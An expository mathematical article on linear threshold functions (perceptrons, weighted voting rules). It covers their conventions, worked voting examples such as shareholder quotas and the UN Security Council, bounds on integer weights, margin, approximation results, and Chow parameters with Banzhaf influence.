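# Linear threshold functions: what weighted-sum decision rules can and cannot represent

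## The definition: a weighted sum, a threshold and a sign

A linear threshold function (LTF) is a rule that turns several yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. Each input has a fixed weight. The rule adds the weights of the yes inputs, subtracts the weights of the no inputs, adds a constant, and returns yes unless the total is negative. A majority vote is an LTF with equal weights, and a vote at a shareholders' meeting is one whose weights are shareholdings. Another example is the perceptron, a simple model of an artificial neuron that sums weighted signals and fires when the sum is large enough.

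Linear threshold functions have different names in different fields. They are called "halfspaces" or "linear separators" in machine learning, "threshold gates" or "perceptrons" in computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem needs), and "weighted majority games" in voting theory (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem and low-weight approximation*). The online catalogue Boolean Zoo, in its entry *Perceptron*, uses "perceptron" and "linear threshold function" as synonyms. In *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) call learning an unknown halfspace arguably the most fundamental problem in machine learning theory.

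Formally, an LTF on n inputs is a function

f(x) = sgn(a0 + a1x1 + a2x2 + ... + anxn),

where every input xi is +1 or -1 and a0, a1, ..., an are real numbers. Throughout, +1 stands for yes and -1 for no, for inputs and output alike. The numbers a1, ..., an are the weights, a0 is the threshold, and the total inside the brackets is the score. The function sgn returns +1 for a positive number and -1 for a negative one, and by convention sgn(0) = +1.

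Authors differ on these conventions, which matters when copying a formula. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014) uses -1 for True, so a formula that computes AND when +1 means True computes OR there. Many computer scientists subtract a threshold θ where the formula above adds a0, so θ = -a0. *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (2026) allows any real numbers as inputs and uses 0 and 1 as outputs.

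### The score is linear, the output is not

Flipping xi from -1 to +1 raises the score by 2ai, whatever the other inputs are, but the effect on the output depends on the other inputs. In a simple majority of three voters, Maj_3, the score is x1 + x2 + x3. If the voters switch from no to yes one after another, the score rises in equal steps through -3, -1, +1 and +3, while the output runs -1, -1, +1, +1. Only the second switch changes the outcome, and which voter makes it depends on the order. A weight therefore measures an input's effect on the score, which can differ greatly from its effect on the outcome.

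On yes/no inputs, a rule can always be rewritten so that no input scores exactly zero. There are only 2^n possible inputs, so if any scores are negative, one of them is closest to zero, at -d, say. Shifting the threshold to raise every score by d/2 gives each tie a score of d/2 and keeps every negative score at or below -d/2, so no output changes. If no score is negative, raising the scores by any positive amount works. The choice of sgn(0) therefore affects how a rule is written but not which rules are LTFs. This argument fails for arbitrary real inputs, because negative scores can then be arbitrarily close to zero.

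The convention sgn(0) = +1 can break the symmetry between yes and no. When the threshold is zero and no ties occur, reversing every input reverses the output. *The Hellinger Conjecture for Antipodal Boolean Functions* (2026) calls such functions antipodal and gives majority on an odd number of inputs as an example. With an even number of equally weighted votes, ties can occur, and the convention resolves them as yes. The paper also considers the neutral alternative, sgn(0) = 0, where the zero stands for the average result of a fair coin toss. The votes then no longer determine the outcome of a tie.

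The threshold can be treated as the weight a0 of an extra input x0. The score a0x0 + a1x1 + ... + anxn then has no constant term, and the rule gives the same outputs as before when x0 is +1. When x0 is -1, it returns the opposite of what the original rule returns with x1, ..., xn all negated. *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (2026) combines this with the removal of ties, so its proofs only need to cover LTFs that have no constant term and whose score is never zero.

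### From a quota to a threshold

Company statutes and treaties rarely mention a score. They state a quota: a motion passes if the yes votes together weigh at least q. To translate, note that (1 + xi)/2 equals 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. If voter i has weight wi and all the weights add up to W, the total yes weight is

Y = w1(1 + x1)/2 + ... + wn(1 + xn)/2 = (W + w1x1 + ... + wnxn)/2.

The condition Y ≥ q then becomes

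(W - 2q) + w1x1 + ... + wnxn ≥ 0.

So the weights carry over unchanged, ai = wi, and the threshold is a0 = W - 2q. The score equals 2(Y - q), twice the surplus over the quota, so a motion that meets the quota exactly has score 0 and passes under the convention sgn(0) = +1. The threshold is zero when the quota is half the total weight and negative when the quota is higher, which biases the rule towards no. Solving for the quota gives q = (W - a0)/2.

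Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which Ada holds 40, Ben 30, Cleo 20 and Dov 10. An ordinary motion needs more than half the shares, so q = 51 and a0 = 100 - 102 = -2. A change to the company's statutes needs three quarters, so q = 75 and a0 = 100 - 150 = -50.

| Voting yes | Yes shares | Weighted sum of votes | Score at q = 51 | Score at q = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Dov | 50 | 0 | -2 (fails) | -50 (fails) |
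| Ada, Cleo | 60 | 20 | 18 (passes) | -30 (fails) |
| Ben, Cleo, Dov | 60 | 20 | 18 (passes) | -30 (fails) |
| Ada, Ben | 70 | 40 | 38 (passes) | -10 (fails) |
| Ada, Ben, Dov | 80 | 60 | 58 (passes) | 10 (passes) |

The ordinary motion passes exactly when Ada and at least one of Ben and Cleo vote for it, or when the other three all vote for it without her. Ben and Cleo are therefore interchangeable, even though Ben has ten more shares. If the threshold rises to three quarters and the shareholdings stay the same, a motion needs the votes of Ada, Ben and at least one of the other two, so Cleo and Dov become interchangeable instead.

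An exercise by O'Donnell has a more extreme case. Six voters have weights 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and the quota is 58. With votes written as 0 and 1, as in the exercise, the score is the yes weight minus 58. With votes written as +1 and -1, the weights add up to 115 and the threshold is 115 - 116 = -1. Any two of the three heaviest voters have a combined weight of at least 59, while one of them with all three lighter voters has at most 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56. The rule is therefore a simple majority of the three heaviest voters, and even the voter with weight 21 never affects the result.

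### Coalitions and simple games

Voting theorists usually describe a rule by listing its winning coalitions. A coalition is any set of voters. It is winning if its members' yes votes alone are enough to pass a decision, and losing otherwise. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (Ley and Merkert, 2026) defines a simple game as a family of winning coalitions in which adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The game is weighted if each voter can be assigned a weight, and a quota chosen, so that the winning coalitions are exactly those whose total weight reaches the quota.

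A coalition S corresponds to the input with xi = +1 for members of S and xi = -1 for everyone else. By the translation above, a weighted rule is an LTF with non-negative weights. An extra yes can therefore never turn a win into a loss, because changing xi from -1 to +1 adds 2ai to the score, and 2ai is not negative.

LTFs in general can have negative weights, which suit inputs that count against a decision. A lender scoring loan applications might give a positive weight to "has a steady income" and a negative one to "has defaulted before". The difference is superficial, since rewording the second input as "has never defaulted" reverses the sign of its weight.

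Ley and Merkert point out that one can check whether proposed weights reproduce a simple game by testing only the minimal winning coalitions (those that lose if any member leaves) and the maximal losing ones (those that win if anyone joins). In the shareholders' ordinary motion, the minimal winning coalitions are Ada with Ben, Ada with Cleo, and the other three shareholders together.

### Corners of a cube

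The 2^n possible votes on n inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, which is a square for n = 2 and an ordinary cube for n = 3. The points where the score is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line for n = 2 and a plane for n = 3. This hyperplane divides space into two halves, hence the name halfspace. A rule is an LTF if and only if some hyperplane has all the rule's yes corners on one side and all its no corners on the other.

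The surface is perpendicular to the weight vector (a1, ..., an), and changing the threshold moves it along that vector without tilting it. For Maj_3, the plane x1 + x2 + x3 = 0 goes through the centre of the cube and leaves four corners on each side. Lowering the threshold from 0 to -2 moves the plane outwards to x1 + x2 + x3 = 2, which separates the corner (+1, +1, +1) from the other seven and gives the unanimity rule. The plane x1 = 0 runs halfway between two opposite faces and gives the dictatorship of voter 1.

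Every LTF has infinitely many sets of weights, because a surface that touches no corner can tilt or shift a little without any corner changing sides.

### A catalogue of rules

The simplest family treats all voters alike and requires at least k yes votes out of n. Every voter gets weight 1, and a0 = n + 1 - 2k. With Y yes votes the score is 2(Y - k) + 1, which is +1 when Y = k and -1 when Y = k - 1, so ties never arise. Setting k = n gives AND, k = 1 gives OR, and k = (n + 1)/2 with n odd gives Maj_n. One of O'Donnell's exercises amounts to showing that this family contains every rule that depends only on the number of yes votes and never turns against the motion because of an extra yes, if the two rules that ignore the votes are included.

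| Rule | Weights | Threshold a0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, n odd | 1 each | 0 |
| AND (everyone must agree) | 1 each | 1 - n |
| OR (one yes is enough) | 1 each | n - 1 |
| Dictator i | 1 for voter i, 0 for the rest | 0 |
| Always yes | 0 each | 1 |
| Five-member committee, three yes votes including the chair's | 3 for the chair, 1 each for the rest | -3 |
| UN Security Council, abstentions set aside | 10 per permanent member, 1 per other member | -48 |

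The committee in the table has a chair with a veto. To find its weights, let the four ordinary members have weight 1 and the chair weight c. The chair and two others must win, so c + 2 ≥ q. The chair and one other must lose, so c + 1 < q. The four others without the chair must also lose, so 4 < q. The choice c = 3, q = 5 meets all three conditions, and with a total weight of 7 the threshold is 7 - 10 = -3. The weighted vote needs no separate veto rule, because the chair's weight is so large that the others cannot reach the quota without it.

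The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive decision needs nine yes votes and no veto from a permanent member. If every member votes yes or no, a single weighted rule covers both conditions. Ley and Merkert give weight 10 to each permanent member, 1 to each of the others, and a quota of 54. The 210 minimal winning coalitions each contain the five permanent members and four others, with a weight of exactly 54. The maximal losing coalitions are the five permanent members with three others, at 53, and everyone except one permanent member, at 50. The total weight is 60, so a0 = 60 - 2 × 54 = -48. Other weights also work. If a permanent member has weight p and the quota is 5p + 4, the only further requirement is that four permanent members and all ten others fall short, 4p + 10 < 5p + 4, which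 holds for any p above 6.

The proviso about abstentions restricts the rule in practice. As the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains, a permanent member that has reservations but does not want to block a resolution may abstain, and the resolution can still pass with nine votes. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes*, record that on 22 May 2015 the Council adopted resolution 2220, on small arms, by nine votes with six abstentions, including China's and Russia's. The nine yes votes came from three permanent and six other members and weigh 36, far below 54. According to the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a handbook on the Council's practice, resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with only one permanent member voting yes, so its yes votes weigh at most 20.

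A weighted sum can still represent the Council's rule when members may abstain, but one yes/no input per member is too few. Each permanent member needs two, "voted yes" and "voted no". The sum adds 1 for every member that votes yes and subtracts 6 for every permanent member that votes no, and a proposal passes if the total is at least 9. Without a veto, this is the nine-vote rule. With a veto, there are at most fourteen yes votes, so the total is at most 14 - 6 = 8 and the proposal fails.

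### Why an if-then rule can also be a weighted sum

A weighted-sum rule can represent trade-offs, in which enough small considerations outweigh a large one. It can also represent a strict order of priority, though this is less obvious. For example, a foundation might first reject every grant application the safety officer objects to. It then accepts any others that the director approves, rejects any still undecided that the outside reviewer objects to, and accepts the rest.

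This is a decision list, which Rivest (1987) introduced in *Learning Decision Lists*. Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, describe it as essentially a nested "if-then-else" statement. It consists of k ordered conditions and a default output. Each condition is a single input or its negation and has an output attached. The list returns the output of the first condition that holds, or the default if none does.

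Such a list can be written as a weighted sum whose weights halve at each step, from 2^k for the first condition to 2 for the last, with 1 for the default. Each condition that holds, along with the default, adds its weight if its output is yes and subtracts it if its output is no. The weights after any condition add up to one less than that condition's own weight, so the first condition that holds determines the sign of the total.

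For the foundation, k = 3. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the votes of the safety officer, the director and the reviewer. "The safety officer objects" is worth -8 when true, that is, -8(1 - x1)/2 = -4 + 4x1. "The director approves" is worth 4(1 + x2)/2 = 2 + 2x2, "the reviewer objects" is worth -2(1 - x3)/2 = -1 + x3, and the default adds 1. The sum is

f(x) = sgn(-2 + 4x1 + 2x2 + x3).

If the safety officer objects, the score is at most -2 - 4 + 2 + 1 = -3. If both the officer and the director approve, it is at least 3. If the officer approves and the director does not, the score is -2 + 4 - 2 + x3 = x3, so the reviewer decides.

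The same construction works for a list of any length, but the weights grow quickly. Klivans and Servedio put the integer weights for a list of length k at about 2^k. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists*, note that this makes such lists a good source of lower bounds for threshold functions, meaning proofs that certain rules need large weights.

The construction works because every question in the list ends the process for one of its two answers. A conditional rule that continues asking questions after either answer may have no weights that represent it. An example is "If the first voter says yes, do what the second says; if the first says no, do the opposite of what the second says." This rule gives yes exactly when the two voters agree. On the square of possible votes, the two yes corners are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate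 them from the two no corners.

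## Normalising the weights, and how large they must be

Every LTF can be represented by infinitely many sets of weights, though no weights represent the rule "the two voters agree", which is not an LTF. Multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number leaves an LTF unchanged because every score keeps its sign. Small shifts of the separating surface also leave it unchanged.

Three positive weights with threshold 0 can vary widely without changing the rule. The weights 2, 2, 1 give the same rule as 1, 1, 1, which is Maj_3, the simple majority of three voters. If the first two voters agree, they outweigh the third by 4 to 1, and if they disagree, they cancel and the third voter decides. In general, three positive weights give Maj_3 whenever each weight is smaller than the sum of the other two, because any two voters then outweigh the third. For example, 3, 4, 5 and 99,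 99, 1 both give Maj_3.

Ties appear at the edge of this region. With weights 2, 1, 1, the weighted sum is 2 - 1 - 1 = 0 when the first voter votes yes and the other two vote no, and it is also 0 when all three votes are reversed. Under the convention sgn(0) = +1 the motion passes in both cases, so the rule is no longer a majority. A motion passes if the first voter wants it or if both of the others do. Adding 1 to the weighted sum gives the same rule without ties. Subtracting 1 also removes the ties but gives a different rule, in which a motion needs the first voter and at least one other.

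For whole-number weights and thresholds, raising the threshold by 1 removes any ties. Flipping input i changes the score by 2ai, which is even, so the scores are either all odd or all even. Ties, which are scores of 0, can occur only if the scores are all even, and then every negative score is -2 or lower. Adding 1 turns 0 into 1 and leaves every negative score at -1 or lower, so no output changes. The results on the size of weights all assume a weighting without ties.

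### Three ways to fix the scale

O'Donnell most often scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1, leaving the threshold out of the sum. This scaling suits probability estimates. If voters independently say yes or no with equal chance, the weighted sum a1x1 + ... + anxn has average 0 and variance a1² + ... + an², so the scaling gives it a standard deviation of 1. By the central limit theorem, its distribution is close to the standard bell curve if no single weight is large. Diakonikolas and Servedio (2011), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, use this to show that if no weight exceeds t in absolute value, the sum lands in a given interval of length s with probability at most s + 2t. For example, with 10,000 equal voters, each weight is 0.01. A lead of at most five votes either way corresponds to an interval of length 0.1, so its probability is at most 0.12.

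In voting, weights are usually written as shares that sum to 1. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dov then hold 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the quota for an ordinary motion is 0.51, and the threshold is 1 - 2 × 0.51 = -0.02. The yes weight Y is the fraction of shares voted in favour. It is also the probability that a shareholder drawn at random, with chances proportional to shareholdings, voted yes.

Whole numbers suit storage and exact proofs. A computer can hold them without rounding, and a nonzero whole-number score is at least 1 away from zero.

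Every LTF can be written with whole-number weights. As Van den Nest (2010) explains in *Quantum matchgate computations and linear threshold gates*, fractions lie arbitrarily close to any real number, so a small change can turn all the weights and the threshold into fractions without changing the rule. Multiplying by a common denominator then makes them whole numbers. Take the weights √2, √3 and √5 with threshold 0. The score closest to zero is √2 + √3 - √5, about 0.91. Rounding the weights down to 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 changes no score by more than 0.1, so the rule stays the same, and multiplying by 10 gives 14, 17 and 22. This rule is Maj_3 again, so the weights 1, 1, 1 also work. *USSR is in P/poly* (2023), which studies the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots is positive, uses this kind of replacement to turn weights containing square roots into whole numbers of limited size.

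A rule can be easier to understand when its weights are the smallest possible whole numbers. The shareholders' ordinary motion passes if Ada and either Ben or Cleo vote for it, or if Ben, Cleo and Dov all do. Dov must have a weight of at least 1, because Ben and Cleo fail without him and succeed with him. Ben and Cleo must each outweigh Dov, because Ada succeeds with either of them but fails with Dov. Ada must outweigh each of Ben and Cleo, because she succeeds with either of them but they fail together. The smallest weights are therefore 3 for Ada, 2 each for Ben and Cleo, and 1 for Dov, with a quota of 5.

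A weighted rule can have more than one smallest weighting, meaning one whose whole-number weights have the smallest possible sum. *On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (2011) reports that with eight voters, 154 weighted rules have exactly two smallest weightings and the rest have one. With nine voters, 76,586 rules have more than one, and some have three. Finding a smallest weighting may also be hard. *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011) formulates the task as an integer linear programme, an optimisation over whole numbers under linear constraints, and reports that no polynomial-time method is known.

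### An upper bound from determinants

No LTF on n inputs needs whole-number weights larger than

2^(-n) (n + 1)^((n+1)/2)

in absolute value. Diakonikolas and Servedio trace a bound of the same order back to 1961 and note that several researchers rediscovered it. Håstad, in *On the size of weights for threshold gates* (1994), proves the version above.

The proof starts with a real-valued weighting without ties, which can be scaled up until every score is at least 1 in absolute value. Among all weightings of the rule with this property, we choose one for which as many corners as possible score exactly +1 or -1, and we call these corners tight. Each tight corner gives a linear equation in the n + 1 unknowns a0, a1, ..., an, with coefficients and right-hand side all equal to +1 or -1.

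These equations have only one solution. If they had more, we could move the weights along a line of solutions without changing the scores of the tight corners. Some other corner's score would change, and in one direction it would move towards zero. If we moved that way and stopped as soon as another corner's score reached +1 or -1, we would have a weighting with more tight corners than the chosen one, which is impossible.

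Cramer's rule now expresses each unknown as a quotient of two determinants of size n + 1 with entries +1 and -1. The denominator is the same for every unknown, so multiplying through by it leaves only the numerators, which are whole numbers. Hadamard's inequality limits the absolute value of a determinant to the product of the lengths of its rows. Each row here has length √(n + 1), so the limit is (n + 1)^((n+1)/2). The determinants are also all divisible by 2^n, because adding the first row to each of the other n rows leaves only the entries -2, 0 and 2 in those rows. Dividing by 2^n gives the bound (n + 1)^((n+1)/2) / 2^n.

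For AND on two inputs, the weighting x1 + x2 - 1 has three tight corners, with scores +1, -1 and -1, and the fourth corner scores -3. The four determinants in Cramer's rule are all 4 or -4, and dividing by 2² = 4 gives the weights 1 and 1 and the threshold -1. For three inputs the bound is 2, and the rule "the first voter or both of the others" reaches it. For larger n the bound far exceeds what familiar rules require. For fifteen inputs it is 131,072, while the Security Council's rule needs no weight above 7.

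Each weight takes on the order of n log n binary digits. (Logarithms are to base 2.) As Van den Nest points out, n² log n digits, up to a constant factor, are therefore enough to write down the whole rule, whereas a list of its outputs has 2^n entries. Proofs still use this bound. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025), for example, begins its main argument by assuming whole-number weights of at most 2^(10 d log d) for d inputs.

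### Comparing two binary numbers

Some simple rules do need very large weights. Suppose that the inputs are the binary digits of two numbers X and Y with m digits each, so n = 2m, and that the output is yes when X is at least Y. Kilic, Sima and Bruck (2022), in *On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights*, call this function COMPARISON. Let x1 and y1 be the last digits, x2 and y2 the ones before them, and so on, with +1 for the digit 1 and -1 for the digit 0. Then the rule is the sign of

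(x1 - y1) + 2(x2 - y2) + 4(x3 - y3) + ... + 2^(m-1)(xm - ym).

This score is twice the difference X - Y. For X = 100 and Y = 011 (4 and 3 in decimal), it is 8 - 4 - 2 = 2. Equal numbers score 0, and a threshold of 1 removes those ties.

The doubling is unavoidable. In any whole-number weighting of the rule, let ui be the weight of X's i-th digit, counting from the last. Fix Y at 2^(k-1), a one followed by k - 1 zeros. The rule accepts X = 2^(k-1) and rejects X = 2^(k-1) - 1, which is a row of k - 1 ones. Moving from the rejected number to the accepted one switches digit k on and all the later digits off, which changes the score by 2uk - 2(u1 + ... + u(k-1)). This change must be positive, so each digit must outweigh all the digits after it combined. The last digit needs a weight of at least 1, the next at least 2, then 4, 8 and so on, up to 2^(m-1).

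| Inputs n | Weights that suffice for every LTF | Largest weight needed to compare two numbers of n/2 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 76 | 8 |
| 16 | about 439,000 | 128 |
| 32 | about 2.6 × 10^15 | 32,768 |
| 64 | about 4.5 × 10^39 | 2,147,483,648 |

Comparing numbers thus requires weights of about 2^(n/2), or 1.41^n. Håstad notes that a counting argument gives the same figure, because there are at least 2^(n²/2) different LTFs and smaller weights cannot produce that many. A slightly more complicated explicit rule requires weights of about 1.62^n. These lower bounds grow like c^n for a constant c, while the upper bound grows like 2^((n log n)/2 - n).

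### Håstad's rule

Håstad closed this gap for every n that is a power of two, n = 2^m. His rule gives each of the n voters an address, a row of m signs, and keeps one tally of the votes for each subset of the m address positions. A voter's ballot counts normally in a tally if the product of the voter's signs at that subset's positions is +1, and in reverse if the product is -1. For the empty subset, the tally is yes votes minus no votes. The n tallies are ordered so that smaller subsets come before larger ones and consecutive subsets differ in at most two positions. The rule returns the sign of the last nonzero tally.

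This resembles a decision list in which each question is a weighted sum, and large weights make it an LTF for the same reason. No tally exceeds n in absolute value, so multiplying the tally in place i by (n + 1)^i lets it outweigh all the earlier tallies combined.

To show that any weighting must be large, Håstad first rewrites it as a sum of the tallies with coefficients c0, c1, and so on. For two neighbours in the list, he then constructs test ballots that make the later tally slightly positive, the earlier one strongly negative and every tally after them zero. If the later subset has k positions, the earlier tally is 2^(k-1) - 1 times as large in magnitude as the later one. The rule must still answer yes, so the later coefficient must compensate. The remaining tallies could interfere, but Håstad chooses the ballots so that the most heavily weighted of them also counts towards no and outweighs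 the rest. Each coefficient is therefore more than 2^(k-1) - 1 times the one before it, for every k from 2 upwards.

Comparing two numbers only requires each weight to be about twice the previous one. In Håstad's rule, the factor between consecutive weights grows with the size of the subset, which averages m/2 = (log n)/2. Multiplying all these factors gives about 2^((n log n)/2 - n), the same growth as the upper bound. For n ≥ 8, each of the n weights must be this large, up to a correction factor of exp(-4n^0.585)/(2n).

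The correction factor matters when n is small. At n = 32 it pushes the proven lower bound below 1, so the theorem gives no information. At n = 64 the lower bound on the weights is about 4 × 10^16, far larger than the weights needed to compare two numbers but far below the upper bound of 4.5 × 10^39.

Alon and Vũ, in *Anti-Hadamard matrices, coin weighing, threshold gates and indecomposable hypergraphs*, simplified the construction and extended it to every n. They build a matrix of entries +1 and -1 whose inverse has enormous entries, so a small change to the right-hand side of the linear equations can greatly change the solution. When n is not a power of two, they write it as a sum of powers of two and join the corresponding matrices together. Some rule on n inputs therefore needs a weight as large as n^(n/2), up to a vanishing correction in the exponent.

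These are worst cases. Håstad also considered rules whose weights are drawn at random from a sphere, and found that with very high probability whole-number weights with a number of digits proportional to n are enough. He left open whether this is typical of threshold functions or specific to that way of drawing them.

### Margin

The margin of a weighting measures how close it comes to a tie. To compute it, we scale the weights and the threshold by the same factor so that a0² + a1² + ... + an² = 1, then take the smallest absolute score over all inputs. The margin of a rule is the largest margin of any of its weightings.

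For Maj_n, each weight is 1/√n and the closest votes score ±1/√n, so the margin is 1/√n. No rule in which every input matters can have a larger margin. For each input i, there is some vote in which flipping that input changes the outcome. The flip changes the score by 2|ai|, and the scores before and after are on opposite sides of zero, each at least the margin away from it, so |ai| is at least the margin. The squares of the n weights sum to at most 1, so the margin is at most 1/√n.

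Comparing two ten-digit binary numbers also takes 20 inputs, but its margin is only about 0.0012, while a majority of 21 inputs has a margin of 0.22. The argument about doubling weights applies here with the margin in place of 1, so the last digit's weight is at least the margin, the next digit's is at least twice the margin, and so on. Since the squares of the weights sum to 1, the margin must be very small.

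Van den Nest proves a general inequality between margin and whole-number weights. He scales the absolute values of the weights and the threshold, instead of their squares, so that they sum to 1. If r is the margin under this scaling, and w is the smallest possible sum of absolute values in a whole-number weighting, threshold included, then

1/r ≤ w ≤ 2(n + 1)/r.

The left half holds because whole-number scores without ties are at least 1 in absolute value, so dividing everything by w leaves a margin of at least 1/w. For the right half, we write the best weights in binary and cut them off d digits after the binary point, where d is the smallest number for which (n + 1)/2^d is less than r. Every score changes by less than r, so no output changes. Multiplying the shortened weights by 2^d gives whole numbers whose absolute values sum to at most 2^d ≤ 2(n + 1)/r.

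Scaling to length 1 instead changes the margin by a factor between 1 and √(n + 1), so the inequality for a margin g under that scaling becomes 1/g ≤ w ≤ 2(n + 1)^(3/2)/g. Under either scaling, a family of rules has a margin that shrinks only polynomially with n if and only if polynomially large whole-number weights suffice for it.

Van den Nest's scaling also allows a lottery that treats the threshold as the weight of an extra voter who always says yes. The lottery draws one voter, with probability equal to the absolute value of that voter's weight, and reports the voter's answer, reversed if the weight is negative. This gives the rule's output with probability at least (1 + r)/2, whatever the votes. For a majority of 101 voters, r is 1/101 and the guarantee is about 50.5%. Van den Nest came to this through quantum computing, showing that circuits built from matchgates, a restricted type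 of quantum operation, can compute LTFs and no other functions, and that their best guaranteed success probability is also (1 + r)/2.

Alon and Vũ show that a corner of the cube can lie only about n^(-n/2) from the hyperplane through n other corners. A hyperplane that must separate such corners therefore has a very small margin.

### What a few errors buy

The weights needed to represent a function exactly can be so large because the rule must be right on every input, including the rare ones whose weighted sum is close to the threshold. If the rule may be wrong on a small fraction e of the 2^n inputs, much smaller weights are enough.

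Comparing two numbers again shows why. A rule can compare only the first k of the m digits and answer yes if those digits are equal. It errs only when the first k digits of X and Y agree but X is smaller. These k digits agree with probability 2^(-k), and X is smaller in fewer than half of those cases. With k = 9, the rule errs on fewer than one input in 1,000. For 32-digit numbers, this reduces the largest weight from 2,147,483,648 to 256.

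When the weights are all of similar size, no small group of inputs decides the outcome, but rounding the weights does little damage. It can only change the output for combinations of inputs whose scores are close to zero, and the bound s + 2t above limits how many of those there are. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* relies on the critical index lemma, which covers both situations. By this lemma, every LTF on yes/no inputs either is close to one that uses few inputs or has most of its weights of roughly the same size.

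In 2007 Servedio used the bell-curve approximation to prove the first bound of this type for all LTFs. Diakonikolas and Servedio improved its dependence on e by first choosing a better weighting of the same rule. With equal weights, the scores in a majority vote are concentrated on a few values, and about 0.8/√n of all inputs score exactly +1. Unequal weights for the same majority can spread these scores out, so that fewer lie close to zero. Diakonikolas and Servedio prove that every LTF has a weighting in which many weights differ clearly from one another, and a theorem of Halász then limits how densely the scores can cluster.

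De and colleagues improved the bound again in 2012. Their algorithm approximates the rule using its Chow parameters, which are the average output and the average of the output times each input. It starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly adds half the difference between the target's Chow parameters and those of the current approximation. Each correction is a whole multiple of a fixed small unit, and the number of rounds does not depend on n, so the weights can be scaled to whole numbers of limited size.

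| Result | Size of whole-number weights for error e |
|---|---|
| Servedio, 2007 | √n × 2^Õ(1/e²) |
| Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2011 | n^(3/2) × 2^Õ(1/e^(2/3)) |
| De and colleagues, 2012 | √n × (1/e)^O(log²(1/e)) |
| Some rules need at least | the larger of √n and (1/e)^Ω(log log(1/e)), up to constant factors |

In the table, O hides a constant factor in an upper bound, Ω hides one in a lower bound, and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. The latest upper bound is therefore better as e shrinks towards zero, but not necessarily at practical error rates. If we set all the hidden factors to 1 and ignore the powers of n, it is smaller than the 2011 bound only when e is below about one in 590,000. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs* (2018) still describes the latest bound as near-optimal, and proves a first bound of this kind for polynomial threshold functions, which are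 the signs of polynomials in the inputs, of any fixed degree.

The last row of the table means that no bound can be polynomial in both n and 1/e. De and colleagues derive this from Håstad's rule by setting e = 1/2^(n+1). A rule that differs from Håstad's on at most this fraction of the 2^n inputs agrees with it on all of them, so it needs weights of about 2^((n log n)/2). A bound polynomial in n and 1/e would only allow weights of about 2^(cn) for some constant c, which is too small once n is large.

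## What identifies a rule: Chow parameters, influence and the number of rules

Very different weights can give the same rule, so weights are a poor guide to power. Suppose that three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 of the 100 seats in a parliament and that a bill needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can pass one alone, so the rule is Maj_3, and the party with 3 seats has as much power as the party with 49. If two of the small party's seats go to the largest party, the seats become 51, 48 and 1. The largest party then decides every vote, and the second party has no power even though it still has 48 seats.

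### Influence and the Banzhaf index

A voter is pivotal if changing its vote would change the outcome. The voter's influence is the probability of being pivotal when all 2^n combinations of votes are equally likely. In the first parliament, each party is pivotal when the other two disagree, so each has influence 1/2. In the second, the influences are 1, 0 and 0.

Voting theorists call the same number the Banzhaf index. It is the fraction of the 2^(n-1) coalitions of the other voters that lose without voter i and win with voter i. (Some authors instead divide the number of such coalitions by the sum of all the voters' counts, so that the indices add up to 1.) In the shareholders' ordinary motion, Ada is pivotal for five of the eight coalitions of the others: Ben alone, Cleo alone, and any two of the three others.

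| Shareholder | Shares | Influence at quota 51 | Influence at quota 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Ben | 30 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Cleo | 20 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Dov | 10 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

On a change to the statutes, Ben has ten fewer shares than Ada but as much influence. However, O'Donnell and Servedio note in *The Chow Parameters Problem* that if one voter in an LTF has more influence than another, that voter's weight is also larger in absolute value.

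The index assumes that every voter decides by tossing a fair coin, which social choice theorists call the impartial culture assumption. It therefore measures what the rule allows, but real voters may behave differently. If two of three equal parties always vote together, the third is never pivotal, whatever its index.

In a simple majority, a voter is pivotal when the other n - 1 votes split evenly. The probability of this is about 0.8/√n, by O'Donnell's estimate of the total influence in Maj_n, so each voter in a country with four times as many voters has half as much influence on the national result. If each country sends one delegate to a council to cast its majority's vote, citizens of different countries have equal influence on the council only if the delegates' influences are proportional to the square roots of the electorates. O'Donnell and Servedio report that designers of voting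 rules for bodies like the European Union usually aim for such a target, based on population. The designers have to find weights that produce given influences, which is the reverse of the calculation in the table.

### Chow parameters and Chow's theorem

The Chow parameters of an LTF are n + 1 numbers that identify it. They are E[f(x)], E[f(x)x1], ..., E[f(x)xn], where E is the average over all 2^n inputs. The first is the share of inputs that give yes minus the share that give no. The parameter for voter i is the share of inputs on which the outcome agrees with the voter minus the share on which it disagrees, and it equals the voter's influence up to sign.

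Voter i's Chow parameter, E[f(x)xi], equals the voter's influence if the weight is positive and minus the influence if it is negative. To see this, pair up the inputs that differ only in voter i's vote. If the voter is not pivotal, f(x) is the same for both inputs while xi changes sign, so the two products f(x)xi cancel. If the voter is pivotal, both products are +1 when the weight is positive, because the outcome follows the vote, and -1 when it is negative.

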